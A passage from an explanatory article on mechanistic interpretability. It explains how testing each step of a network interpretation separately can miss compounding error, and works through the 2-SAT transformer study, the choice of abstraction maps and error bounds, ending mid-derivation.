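# Compositional error in mechanistic interpretations: why checking each part does not validate the whole

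## What a mechanistic interpretation claims, and two ways to test it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Training, rather than an engineer, sets a network's numerical weights, often billions of them, and nobody can read an algorithm directly from those numbers. Researchers therefore write a short, human-readable program, called a mechanistic interpretation, and claim that its steps match those the network computes.

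Researchers mostly test an interpretation's claim one step at a time. This can miss compositional error, in which every step passes its own test but the steps, run in sequence, produce results that diverge from the network's.

### Two programs side by side

A neural network is a chain of functions. The first function takes the input, each later function takes the previous one's output, and the last one produces the prediction. The intermediate outputs are long lists of numbers called activations. We write $f_1, \dots, f_n$ for the functions, $a_0$ for the input and $a_i = f_i(a_{i-1})$ for the activations after function $i$. The analyst chooses where to divide the chain, so one function may be a single layer or a block of several.

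The interpretation is another chain, $g_1, \dots, g_n$, with the same number of steps. Its states are symbols that a person can read, so comparing the two programs requires an abstraction map, which translates the activations $a_i$ into the corresponding symbol, $s_i$.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, give a small example. They trained a two-layer transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The formula "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is satisfiable, since it comes out true when x₀ is true and the other two are false. The network's formulas had ten such clauses and up to five variables. The interpretation has three steps:

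1. Split the string of symbols into a list of clauses. This matches the network's first block.
2. Evaluate the formula under different truth assignments and output a list of 34 yes-or-no values. This matches the second block up to 34 of its hidden neurons.
3. Return "satisfiable" if any of the values is yes. This matches the rest of the network.

Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so a brute-force search is within reach of even a small network.

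### What it takes to be faithful

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two standards for such a program. It has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the model's states at the same points, over some distribution of inputs. An interpretation can therefore have high explanatory faithfulness on ten-clause formulas but not on longer ones.

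Behavioural faithfulness is the weaker standard, because different procedures can give the same answers. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the product. Both return 5,050. Someone who used the multiplication formula to explain the first program would predict its output correctly but be wrong about its intermediate steps. That error matters to anyone who wants to edit a step of the computation or predict what a network will do on untested inputs.

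Several explanations can also fit the same neural network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two bits is 1). They then enumerated candidate explanations, which is feasible only at about that size. Many different sub-networks reproduced XOR without error, and within a single sub-network, several ways of assigning logic gates to neurons fitted the activations. Two rival algorithms also scored perfectly on a test that swaps internal states between inputs and compares the effects on the output. So even some tests of a network's internal states don't single out one explanation. Nobody can check by enumeration whether large networks allow as many rival explanations, and Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique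 to be useful.

A readable program can't be expected to agree with the model on every input, so Palumbo and colleagues measure how often it fails. The analyst chooses an equality, such as "the interpretation's output equals the model's output", and a distribution of inputs. The error rate, ε, is the share of inputs from that distribution on which the equality fails. The analyst estimates it by running both programs on test inputs and counting the failures. Palumbo and colleagues found no failures of one equality in a test set of 80,000 formulas, but they report an ε of 0.0000374 rather than zero because they always give the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. If the true failure rate were that high, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no failures. Each ε applies to one equality and one distribution of inputs, so a single interpretation has several.

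### The model's state or the interpretation's state

Suppose the analyst wants to test step 3 of an interpretation. The input for step 3 can come from two places.

The analyst can run the model, stop after its second function, translate the activations and give the resulting symbol to step 3. For step $i$ in general, the equality under test is

$$g_i(s_{i-1}) = s_i.$$

Palumbo and colleagues call this component equivalence. Alternatively, the analyst can run the interpretation from the input and give step 3 whatever steps 1 and 2 produced. Write $r_0 = s_0$ for the translated input and $r_i = g_i(r_{i-1})$ for the interpretation's own running state. The equality is then

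$$r_i = s_i,$$

which they call prefix equivalence, a prefix being the first $i$ steps run in sequence. Both equalities have the same target, the model's state $s_i$. They differ in what goes into the step. Under component equivalence every step starts from a correct state, so a mistake in step 1 can never reach step 2.

A toy chain shows how much this can matter. The states are the digits 0 to 9, and at each of three steps the model adds 3 and keeps the last digit. From 4 it goes to 7, then 0, then 3. The interpretation follows the same rule, except that it sends 9 to 3 when the model sends 9 to 2. All ten digits are equally likely as inputs, and the analyst accepts an ε of up to 0.10. The two programs agree at every step on seven of the ten inputs. The table gives the other three, with wrong values in bold.

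| Input | Model's states after steps 1, 2, 3 | Interpretation's steps, each given the model's preceding state | Interpretation run from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 9, 2 | 6, 9, **3** | 6, 9, **3** |
| 6 | 9, 2, 5 | 9, **3**, 5 | 9, **3**, **6** |
| 9 | 2, 5, 8 | **3**, 5, 8 | **3**, **6**, **9** |

Each step is wrong on exactly one input in ten when given the model's own state, so its ε is 0.10 and it passes. When the interpretation is run from the input, it is wrong on one input in ten after step 1, two in ten after step 2, and three in ten after step 3. Its final ε is 0.30, three times the analyst's limit.

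On the input 9, step 2 receives a 3 and returns a 6, which is what the model would do with a 3. The only problem with step 2 on this input is that it started from the wrong digit, and a test that always supplies the right digit cannot detect that.

Errors can also disappear before the final output. If the last step in both programs instead tests whether the digit is below 5, the interpretation still has a 3 after step 2 where the model has a 2, and a 6 where the model has a 5, but both programs give the same answers. The final ε falls to zero, so comparing only outputs would not reveal that the interpretation's state after step 2 is still wrong on two inputs in ten.

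If no step ever errs, the two ways of testing agree, because a correct $s_0$ gives a correct $s_1$, which gives a correct $s_2$, and so on down the chain. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They require an interpretation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it explains, and they argue that the behaviour of the whole then necessarily follows. That is right for exact reconstruction, but their definition also allows each component a tolerance (a distance between functions, whereas ε is a share of inputs), and how far the whole can drift is then a separate question. They also warn that if the analyst cuts the network in the wrong places, the descriptions of the pieces can be "locally correct while remaining globally uninformative".

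Component equivalence is still a useful test because it shows where a fault lies. On the input 9, it finds an error only at step 1, whereas the run from the input is wrong at all three steps. But it is not sufficient alone. Palumbo and colleagues take as a typical example the best-known interpretation of a complete small model, Neel Nanda and colleagues' (2023) account of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues tested the steps individually but not in sequence. The interpretation held up when Palumbo and colleagues ran the missing tests, though the result depends on what one counts as equal.

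### Working inside a network

Comparing states does not show whether a state matters for the output. Researchers test this by patching, which means pausing a run, overwriting some activations with other values (often recorded on a different input) and letting the rest of the network finish. If the output changes, it depended on something in those activations. Patching can also test an interpretation at the output. A concretization map translates the interpretation's symbol back into activations, the analyst writes these into the network, and the prediction should stay the same. Here too, the symbol can come from one step of the interpretation given the model's own state, or from the interpretation's first $i$ steps run in sequence.

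A circuit is a part of the network that produces one behaviour. It consists of some of the neurons or attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) and the connections among them. One much-studied circuit, in the language model GPT-2 small, completes a sentence with the right person's name. Some of its heads detect a name that has already occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. A common check is circuit error, an ε that compares only outputs. Méloux and colleagues define it as the share of inputs on which the circuit alone and the full model give different outputs.

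Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so work on larger models tends to use other units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, with some reconstruction error left over. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to reproduce the output of an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer block that processes each text position separately) from that layer's input. In the standard architecture, which *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) adapts to compare two versions of a model, an encoder turns the input into the strengths of many features, and a decoder turns those strengths back into a vector of the model's width. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. A cross-layer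 transcoder also writes to later layers.

Swapping some or all of a network's layers for substitutes like these gives a replacement model. Its predictions should stay close to the original's while far fewer units are active. How well it does depends on what one measures. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests a substitute that needs less compute in Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google. The substitute is a pruned set of the model's own neurons, followed by a trained linear map. It keeps predictions closer to the original's than transcoders do, but reproduces the layer's output substantially worse. The paper concludes that some of the structure transcoders capture has no bearing on the model's behaviour, which may well be true. Still, a reader who wants the internal states to match, and not only the predictions, would prefer the transcoders.

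When several substitutes are in place, the analyst again has to decide what input each one receives. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three protocols for MLP layers. Single-layer replacement inserts one substitute and leaves the other layers unchanged. Clean-input replacement inserts all of them but gives each the activation that the original model computed. Error-propagating replacement gives each substitute what the earlier ones produced, including their errors. Substitutes that copied every layer's computation exactly would score about the same under all three, so a wide gap between the clean-input and error-propagating scores is a sign of compositional error. In the toy chain, every digit occurs in normal running, but in a real network an early substitute may output an activation that the original network never produces. Tests on recorded activations don't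 show how a later substitute behaves when it receives such an activation.

### The origin in program analysis

Computer scientists faced a version of this problem long before anyone tried to interpret a transformer. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gives a general theory for determining what a program can do without running it on every input. The analyst replaces the program's actual values with coarser ones, such as the sign of each number, and runs the program on those. The sign of a product follows exactly from the signs of its factors, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could have any sign, so the analysis has to leave it open. An abstraction function maps actual values to coarse ones, and a concretization function maps coarse values back to actual ones.

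An analysis can make each coarse step as precise as possible and still give an imprecise overall result. Suppose a program sets y = x and then z = x − y, so z is always 0. If the analysis stores only a range for each variable and x lies between 0 and 1, it gives y the range 0 to 1, which is exact. Subtracting any two numbers in that range gives a result between −1 and 1, which is also exact for subtraction on its own. But the analysis then gives z the range −1 to 1 instead of 0, because the ranges don't record that x and y are equal.

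Palumbo and colleagues apply this framework to networks. The network is the program, the interpretation is its coarse version, and the abstraction and concretization maps translate between the two. Their requirement that the approximation respect how the program is composed also comes from this framework. It leads to their two compositional axioms, which are prefix equivalence and its counterpart at the model's output, prefix replaceability.

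Abstract interpretation is sound, meaning that its coarse answer always includes the true one, but this guarantee does not carry over to interpretations of networks. The range from −1 to 1 is vague, yet it contains the true answer, 0, and a chain of sound steps stays sound however vague it gets. An interpretation of a network outputs a single symbol at each step. If that symbol is wrong, the next step still starts from it, and the result may exclude the true state.

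## Setting up the test: the parts, the translation maps and what counts as equal

Before testing an interpretation, the analyst has to decide where to cut the network, how to translate between activations and symbols, and which differences between states to ignore. These decisions can change the error rate from almost zero to more than half of the inputs. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their 2025 paper, describes all three decisions for the small transformer that decides 2-SAT.

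### The 2-SAT transformer

They generated two million random ten-clause formulas, half of them satisfiable, and labelled them with Z3, a standard solver. The model reads each formula as 41 tokens, with four for each clause (two brackets and two literals) and a colon at the end. A literal is a variable or its negation. The token the model predicts after the colon is its answer, "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. The model has two blocks, each made of attention followed by an MLP, and it answers 99.76% of test formulas correctly. A solver that was always right would therefore be an imperfect interpretation of the model, because it would disagree with the model on the other 0.24%.

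The evidence for step 1, in which the first block parses the formula into clauses, came from the attention weights. In the first block, the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the literal before it, so its position can store the whole clause. In the second block, attention falls mainly on those positions. Palumbo and colleagues did not analyse the first block's MLP. They guessed that the block as a whole parses the formula, and used the later tests to check this guess.

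Attention patterns explained much less in the second block, so the researchers turned to the 512 hidden neurons of its MLP. Everything after those neurons is linear, so each neuron has a single weight that sets how strongly it pushes the answer towards "s". Only 35 of the weights are non-negligible, and one of those 35 neurons is rarely active. The other 34 all have positive weights, so none of them can push towards "u". This suggested that each neuron detects formulas that are true under particular assignments.

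Palumbo and colleagues wrote down two readings of what each neuron detects:

- **Disjunctions only.** The neuron answers yes if the formula is true under any assignment on a short list. An assignment goes on the list if the neuron's average activation, over formulas which that assignment satisfies, is above 0.5.
- **Decision trees.** A standard learning algorithm predicts from all 32 assignments whether the neuron's activation will be above 0.5. A tree can express a rule such as "yes if the formula is true under the first assignment, unless it is also true under the second".

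The trees are harder to read than the lists, but unlike the lists, they can represent neurons whose activation drops when the formula is true under a certain assignment. In their conference slides, Palumbo and colleagues call the result an "approximate brute-force evaluation".

The evidence for step 3, a logical OR, is that all 34 weights are above 2.9, so one strongly active neuron is enough to make the model answer "s".

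### Where to cut the network

A decomposition is a list of parts that, run in order, make up exactly the original network. The 2-SAT model has three parts, separated by cuts after the first block and at the second block's hidden neurons.

The tests check less when an interpretation has fewer parts. If the whole network is one part, component equivalence and prefix equivalence are the same test, which compares only final answers. If Palumbo and colleagues had merged their second and third parts, they would not have compared the 34 yes-or-no values with the neurons, which is where the two readings differ most from the model (ε is 0.182 for the trees and 0.309 for the disjunctions). The merged interpretation would have looked better even though the program was the same.

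Cutting the model in more places makes the test more demanding, but each cut needs a claim about what the activations at that point mean, and a map in each direction. Cutting the first block between its attention and its MLP would have required an account of what the MLP adds, which Palumbo and colleagues didn't have. Inventing an intermediate symbol would not have helped, because the test could then fail due to a badly chosen symbol even if the block does parse, and the analyst would have trouble telling this apart from a failure to parse.

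A transformer block has a residual connection, which carries a vector around the MLP and adds it back afterwards. The network's state at the cut through the hidden neurons therefore consists of both the neurons' activations and this vector. A map that ignored the vector could still read the neurons, but its output would not be enough to restart the network from that point.

### Translating in both directions

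Let $\alpha_i$ be the abstraction map at cut $i$, so that $s_i = \alpha_i(a_i)$, and let $\gamma_i$ be the concretization map. Comparing states needs only $\alpha_i$, while tests at the model's output need $\gamma_i$ as well. For the interpretation's first $i$ steps run in sequence, prefix replaceability requires

$$f_n(\cdots f_{i+1}(\gamma_i(r_i))\cdots) = a_n.$$

Component replaceability is the same, except that $g_i(s_{i-1})$ takes the place of $r_i$, so that only step $i$ comes from the interpretation.

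To recognise a clause in a vector of 128 numbers at the first cut, Palumbo and colleagues computed one representative vector for every possible clause. They ran the first block with its attention restricted to the clause's own two literals, repeated the run in each of the ten clause positions, and averaged the results. The abstraction map takes the activation at the second literal of each clause and returns the clause whose representative vector points most nearly in the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity. The concretization map writes the representative vectors back into the ten second-literal positions. At each of the other 31 positions, including the colon, it writes that position's average activation.

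Writing back this way loses information. On the test formulas, the parser's clauses always matched the model's except in the order of the literals, yet replacing the first block with the parser and the two maps still gave an ε of 0.0418 at the output. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the changed answers to replacing the colon's own activation with an average, and to the representative vectors leaving out the influence of earlier clauses.

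At the second cut, the abstraction map returns "yes" for each of the 34 neurons whose activation is above 0.5. In the other direction, every "yes" becomes an activation of 2, every other hidden neuron gets zero, and the vector on the residual path gets its average value. The number 2 is arbitrary, and well above the threshold. Palumbo and colleagues found that this amplification made a large difference to prefix replaceability at this cut:

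| Reading of the neurons | ε with "yes" written back as 2 | ε without the amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.0128 | 0.249 |
| Disjunctions only | 0.0029 | 0.135 |

Both columns use the same interpretation. An analyst using a lower value would have reported that the interpretation changes the model's answer on up to a quarter of formulas.

The weights suggest why. The second block's attention pushes the answer away from "s" by a fairly constant amount, which active neurons have to overcome. The symbol "yes" covers both a neuron set to 2, which contributes at least 2 × 2.9 = 5.8 towards "s", and a neuron just above the threshold, which may contribute only about 1.45. When a formula activates only one neuron, a low written-back value may not be enough to change the answer.

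Picking the value that works is mostly legitimate, because the value is the same for every formula and so can't carry information about any particular one. The OR also describes the model's ordinary running well. When step 3 gets the yes-or-no values read from the model's own neurons, its output differs from the model's answer with an ε of only 0.00433. But the low figures in the table apply to a network whose neurons have been set to a strong, uniform activation, so they aren't a reliable guide to interventions at other strengths.

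### What counts as equal

Two sets of activations computed in different ways will almost never be exactly equal, but the symbols they translate to can be. This is one reason to translate activations into symbols before comparing them. The analyst still has to specify which symbols count as equal.

For the parser, Palumbo and colleagues count "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause. With that rule, there are no mismatches and ε is 0.0000374. If the literals also have to be in the right order, ε is 0.849.

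Part of that jump comes from comparing ten clauses at once, because a single reversed clause makes the whole list count as wrong. If reversals were independent, a rate of about 17% per clause would make 85% of the lists wrong, since 0.83 to the tenth power is about 0.15. So the map could still get the order right in most clauses, despite the strict figure. But an interpretation that claimed to recover the formula exactly as written would be false.

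Palumbo and colleagues ignore the order because it makes no difference to the logic and because the second block's behaviour does not vary much with it. The second reason matters more, since an interpretation is a claim about this network, and a network can easily respond to a difference that has no logical importance. If the second block had treated "x₀ or x₁" differently from "x₁ or x₀", ignoring the order would have hidden a real error that could have changed the result of the next step.

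An equality can also be so loose that it tests nothing. If two parsed formulas counted as equal whenever both had ten clauses, ε would be as low as the test set allowed, and any parser that returned ten clauses would pass.

The same choice comes up at the output, where Palumbo and colleagues compare only whether "s" is the model's top-ranked token. A replacement that made the model much less sure of every answer without changing any of them would have no errors on this measure. This comparison is reasonable for a yes-or-no task, but it would discard a lot of information for a language model, whose users may care about the probabilities.

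### Maps that do the computation themselves

A false interpretation can pass every test if the abstraction map is powerful enough. The first block of the 2-SAT model only parses the formula, but suppose an interpretation claims that this block decides whether the formula is satisfiable and that the rest of the network only passes the answer along. The block's activations contain all ten clauses, so an abstraction map could read the clauses, try all 32 assignments and return "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". This would match the output of the interpretation's first step, which is also a solver. At the second cut, the map could get the answer by taking the OR of the 34 neurons.

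Tests at the output would not expose this either. The concretization maps could store the activations of one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula that the model classifies correctly, and write back whichever set fits the answer. Since the model is right on 99.76% of formulas and the OR of its neurons nearly always agrees with it, each of the four tests would fail on less than 1% of formulas. The abstraction map would be doing the search for an assignment, but the analyst would credit it to the first block.

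*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for causal abstraction, a theory in which a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. The paper's test patches in values from a second input and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. An alignment map determines which part to overwrite by re-expressing a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable of the algorithm. The map is reversible, so it serves as both an abstraction map and a concretization map.

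Sutter and colleagues show that if any reversible function may serve as the alignment map, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the task it solves. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has, for each possible output, some activation that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables. They argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

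The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, as they acknowledge, and its existence doesn't mean anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. So they also trained maps and tested them on held-out inputs. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), the same name completion that the GPT-2 small circuit performs. The algorithm finds which of the two names is repeated and returns the other. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly on this test, even when the models were untrained, with random weights. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

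This result is not a fair objection to the 2-SAT interpretation. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's output agree with the algorithm, whereas Palumbo and colleagues built theirs from averages and a threshold. One map picks the clause with the highest cosine similarity, which amounts to picking the largest of several weighted sums, and the map at the second cut compares one neuron at a time with 0.5, so neither could search through assignments.

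Restricting maps to linear functions, perhaps followed by a simple comparison like these, therefore rules out the worst abuses. But a linear map can miss information that a network stores in some other way, and then a correct interpretation fails the test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map may be, and I don't think anyone else has found one. Building the same maps for an untrained copy of the network is a useful check. If the interpretation passes there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced.

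### Putting a branching circuit in sequence

All these tests assume a chain, in which each part receives only the output of the part before it. Most published circuits branch, but an analyst can turn a branching circuit into a chain by making each step return everything that any later step will need, including values it only passes along. The pair at the 2-SAT model's second cut is an example. Transformers suit this treatment because at each text position they keep a running sum, called the residual stream, that every layer adds its output to and later layers take as input.

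Palumbo and colleagues sketch such a conversion for the name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced that circuit to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. The circuit branches because the name movers depend on both the repetition signal, which comes through the other heads, and the names themselves, which they read directly from earlier in the sentence.

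These roles can be arranged as a chain of three steps:

1. Take the sentence and return the list of names (Mary, John, John), together with the fact that John is repeated.
2. Return the same list, together with an instruction to avoid John.
3. Return the name that is left, Mary.

Step 2 passes the list of names through unchanged so that step 3 can use it. A cut before layer 9 keeps the three name movers together, since two are in layer 9 and one is in layer 10.

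The program is now sequential, but anyone who tried to compute an ε for it would find gaps in the published description. It is unclear, to begin with, what symbol the repetition signal should become. Wang and colleagues describe the signal as the position of the repeated name, and for some heads also as a sign that a repetition has occurred. A position, a yes-or-no flag and a name are different symbols, and they need different maps. "Avoid John" is no more precise. The S-inhibition heads reduce attention to John by some amount, and the description gives no threshold below which a name counts as removed. (The name movers' average attention to the correct name is 0.59.)

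Step 3 has a similar problem, because several heads write to the output at once. Besides the name movers, negative name movers push against the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may keep the model from being overconfident. Backup name movers normally do little but take over when the regular ones are disabled. The description has no rule for combining all of these heads' outputs into one name. The backups particularly complicate replaceability tests, since overwriting part of the network may activate heads that were inactive in the run the interpretation describes.

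The largest gap is in the MLPs. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and left the MLPs running as usual. The model still performed well with any one MLP after the first disabled, but it could not do the task with all of these later MLPs disabled. A chain that covers the whole network must include them in its steps, but the published account gives them no role. Anyone who assigns them a role will be testing a more specific interpretation than the published one.

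## What passing every single-part test guarantees

Testing every step of an interpretation on the model's own states gives an error rate for each step. The limit these rates place on the error of the whole interpretation depends on what the analyst compared. If the tests compared states exactly, the error rate of the whole is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If they compared only outputs, the steps' error rates place no limit on the error of the whole. When states are vectors and the analyst measures distances between them, the limit depends on how much each step magnifies the errors it receives.

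### The two tests in full

Component equivalence requires that, for every step $i$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,g_i(s_{i-1}) = s_i\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is an input to the whole network, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each step must turn the model's preceding state into the model's next state on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs, so ε is at least the error rate of the worst step. Because the sampling happens at the network's input, step $i$ is tested only on states that the model produces.

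Component replaceability moves the comparison to the output. Write $F_i$ for the rest of the network after cut $i$, that is, $f_{i+1}$ to $f_n$ run in order. Then, for every $i$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,F_i(\gamma_i(g_i(s_{i-1}))) = a_n\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The model runs up to cut $i-1$, the interpretation computes the next step, and the model runs the rest. To pass the test, the model must give the same answer as it would without the swap.

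An interpretation can pass either test and fail the other. The 2-SAT parser matches the model's clauses, but swapping it in changes about 4% of answers. The decision trees differ from the model's neurons on about 18% of formulas, but swapping them in changes only about 1% of answers.

### Exact matching

Take a single input and suppose that the interpretation's running state is correct after step $i$, so $r_i = s_i$. Suppose also that step $i+1$ passes its component test on this input. Then

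$$r_{i+1} = g_{i+1}(r_i) = g_{i+1}(s_i) = s_{i+1}.$$

The first equality defines the running state, the second holds because $r_i = s_i$, and the third is the component test. So the running state can be wrong after step $i+1$ only if it was already wrong after step $i$ or step $i+1$ fails its test.

Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which the running state is wrong after step $i$, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the limit on every step's component error. The inputs that belong to at least one of two groups can't outnumber the two groups added together, so

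$$p_{i+1} \le p_i + \varepsilon_0.$$

The first step starts from $r_0 = s_0$, so its two tests are the same and $p_1 \le \varepsilon_0$. Each further step adds at most another $\varepsilon_0$, which gives

$$p_i \le i\,\varepsilon_0.$$

Palumbo and colleagues derive this bound and note that it becomes useless once the number of steps reaches $1/\varepsilon_0$, because it then allows an error on every input.

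They also give a somewhat better bound for independent failures, where a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The running state is correct after step $i$ whenever all of the first $i$ steps pass on that input. With independence, that happens on at least a share $(1-\varepsilon_0)^i$ of inputs, so

$$p_i \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon_0)^i.$$

| Error rate of each step | Number of steps | Limit on the whole | Limit if failures are independent |
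|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 100% (no guarantee) | 63% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 9.5% |

Assuming that steps fail independently makes little difference when the limit on the whole chain's failure rate is low enough to be useful. To keep the failure rate of a 100-step chain within 5%, the analyst has to hold each step to 0.05% without the assumption and to 0.051% with it. Showing with 95% confidence that one step meets the 0.05% limit takes about 6,000 test inputs with no failures.

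Failures at different steps are often not independent. An unusually long or odd input may cause failures at several steps, and for given failure rates, this overlap means fewer inputs are affected overall. If all 100 steps fail on the same 1% of inputs, the running state is wrong on at most that 1%. The analyst can measure the overlap by recording which steps fail on each test input. The share of inputs with at least one failure is an upper bound on $p_n$, and it is never higher than the sum of the separate failure rates.

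The sum of the component rates is often much lower than the number of steps times the worst rate. For the decision-tree version of the 2-SAT interpretation, the three component rates are 0.0000374, 0.182 and 0.00433. Their sum is 0.186, while three times the worst rate is 0.546. Each rate is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so the chance that at least one of the three is too low could be as high as 15%. With 100 steps, the analyst would need a much stricter confidence level for each.

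### A case that reaches the limit

The toy chain of digits reaches the linear limit, since its three steps each had an ε of 0.10 and its final ε was 0.30. A longer chain can reach it too. In one example, the inputs are divided into 100 equal slices, numbered 1 to 100. The model's state is the slice number and a flag that starts at 0, and every step of the model leaves both unchanged. Step $i$ of the interpretation also leaves both unchanged, except that it sets the flag to 1 for inputs in slice $i$.

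Each of the 100 steps is wrong on only 1% of inputs when it is given the model's own state. But when the interpretation runs from the input, the errors accumulate. The flag is wrong for slice 1 after step 1, for slices 1 and 2 after step 2, and for every input after step 100, so the program as a whole is always wrong.

This happens because each step fails on a different slice and no later step repairs the damage.

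The guarantee from prefix tests to component tests is much stronger. If the running state is correct at cuts $i-1$ and $i$, step $i$ passes its component test. So if the prefix error is at most ε at every cut, no step's component error exceeds 2ε, however long the chain is.

The proof of the linear bound also depends on what counts as equal. Its second equality, $g_{i+1}(r_i) = g_{i+1}(s_i)$, is obvious when $r_i$ and $s_i$ are identical. If clauses with reversed literals also count as equal, as in the 2-SAT tests, the bound holds only if the interpretation's next step treats those clauses alike, which it does in the 2-SAT case. A rule such as "equal if within 0.01" would break the proof, since the next step might map two nearby states to states that are far apart.

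### Output tests alone

Component replaceability does not imply a similar bound. Suppose the model's state is a single number, which is 0 on every input. The model's first two steps leave the number unchanged, and its last step outputs "yes" if the number is at least 1. The interpretation has the same last step, but its first two steps each add 0.6. The abstraction and concretization maps do not change the number.

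| Steps taken from the interpretation | Number reaching the last step | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no |
| Step 1 only | 0.6 | no |
| Step 2 only | 0.6 | no |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 1.2 | **yes** |

No single swap changes the output, so component replaceability holds with an ε of zero. Swapping both steps changes the output on every input, so prefix replaceability at step 2 has an ε of 1, the worst possible value.

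The model's state is 1 away from the point where the answer changes. One wrong step uses up 0.6 of that margin, so swapping in either step alone leaves the answer the same, but swapping in both uses up 1.2 and changes it. If each step used up 0.4 instead, the answer would survive both swaps together. The analyst sees only whether the answer changed, so the single-swap results would look identical in the two cases.

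Redundancy can have the same effect. Palumbo and colleagues describe a branching network in which two parts carry out the same computation and the rest of the network needs the information they hold. If the interpretation is wrong about both parts, replacing one may change nothing, because the other still supplies that information. To catch this, the analyst has to replace several parts at once. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a requirement that covers every combination of parts, which means more than a million combinations for just twenty parts. They say that nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

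Replaceability has a proven bound under two strong conditions. Every part of the model must be invertible, which means it never sends two different states to the same result, and each concretization map must be the exact inverse of the abstraction map.

These conditions turn the output test into a test of states. If a swap leaves the final output unchanged, and no later part merges different states, then the state at the cut must also be unchanged:

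$$\gamma_i(g_i(s_{i-1})) = a_i.$$

Translating both sides into symbols gives $g_i(s_{i-1}) = s_i$, which is component equivalence. By the earlier proof, the running state is then correct on all but a fraction $i\,\varepsilon_0$ of inputs. When the state is correct, writing it back restores the model's exact activations, so the model gives its usual answer.

Few realistic interpretations, if any, are likely to meet these conditions. The counterexample violates them only at its last step, which gives the same answer for 0 and 0.6, but every classifier has a step like that. A model with a yes-or-no output could be invertible from end to end only if it had at most two possible inputs. The condition on the maps also fails, because abstraction maps are meant to discard detail. At the 2-SAT model's second cut, the map leaves out 478 of the 512 hidden neurons.

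### Combining the two tests

An analyst who has run both single-part tests can get a bound without assuming invertibility. Suppose steps 1 to $i-1$ all pass component equivalence on some input. Then $r_{i-1} = s_{i-1}$, so step $i$ receives the same symbol from the interpretation as it would from the model. Replacing the whole prefix therefore writes the same activations into the network as replacing step $i$ alone.

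It follows that replacing the prefix can change the answer only if one of the first $i-1$ steps fails component equivalence or if replacing step $i$ alone also changes the answer. Let $\varepsilon_c$ be the limit on component equivalence error and $\varepsilon_r$ the limit on component replaceability error. The error of prefix replaceability at step $i$ is then at most

$$(i-1)\,\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_r.$$

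Palumbo and colleagues start from component replaceability alone and don't state this bound, but it follows directly from their definitions. The bound gives no guarantee in the threshold example because both wrong steps fail component equivalence on every input. That failure would have alerted the analyst to the fault immediately.

At the 2-SAT model's second cut, the bound is almost exact. For the decision trees, replacing the second step alone gives an ε of 0.0128. Adding the parser's 0.0000374 barely changes that, and the measured ε for the whole prefix is also 0.0128. The bound is much looser at the output, because $\varepsilon_c$ must now account for the poorly matched neurons.

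### Real-valued states

Exact matching suits symbols better than continuous quantities. One step of the modular-addition interpretation outputs sines and cosines. When Palumbo and colleagues rounded them to one decimal place and compared them with the model's, ε was 1. A substitute layer such as a transcoder is also almost never exactly right, so the analyst needs to know how large its error is.

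Let $d(u, v)$ be the distance between two states, and let $e_i = d(r_i, s_i)$ be the error of the running interpretation after step $i$. Two numbers limit how fast this error can grow. The number δ limits each step's error on the model's own states, which is what a single-part test measures:

$$d(g_{i+1}(s_i),\, s_{i+1}) \le \delta.$$

The number $L$, known as a Lipschitz constant, limits how far the interpretation's step can stretch the difference between any two states $u$ and $v$ that it receives:

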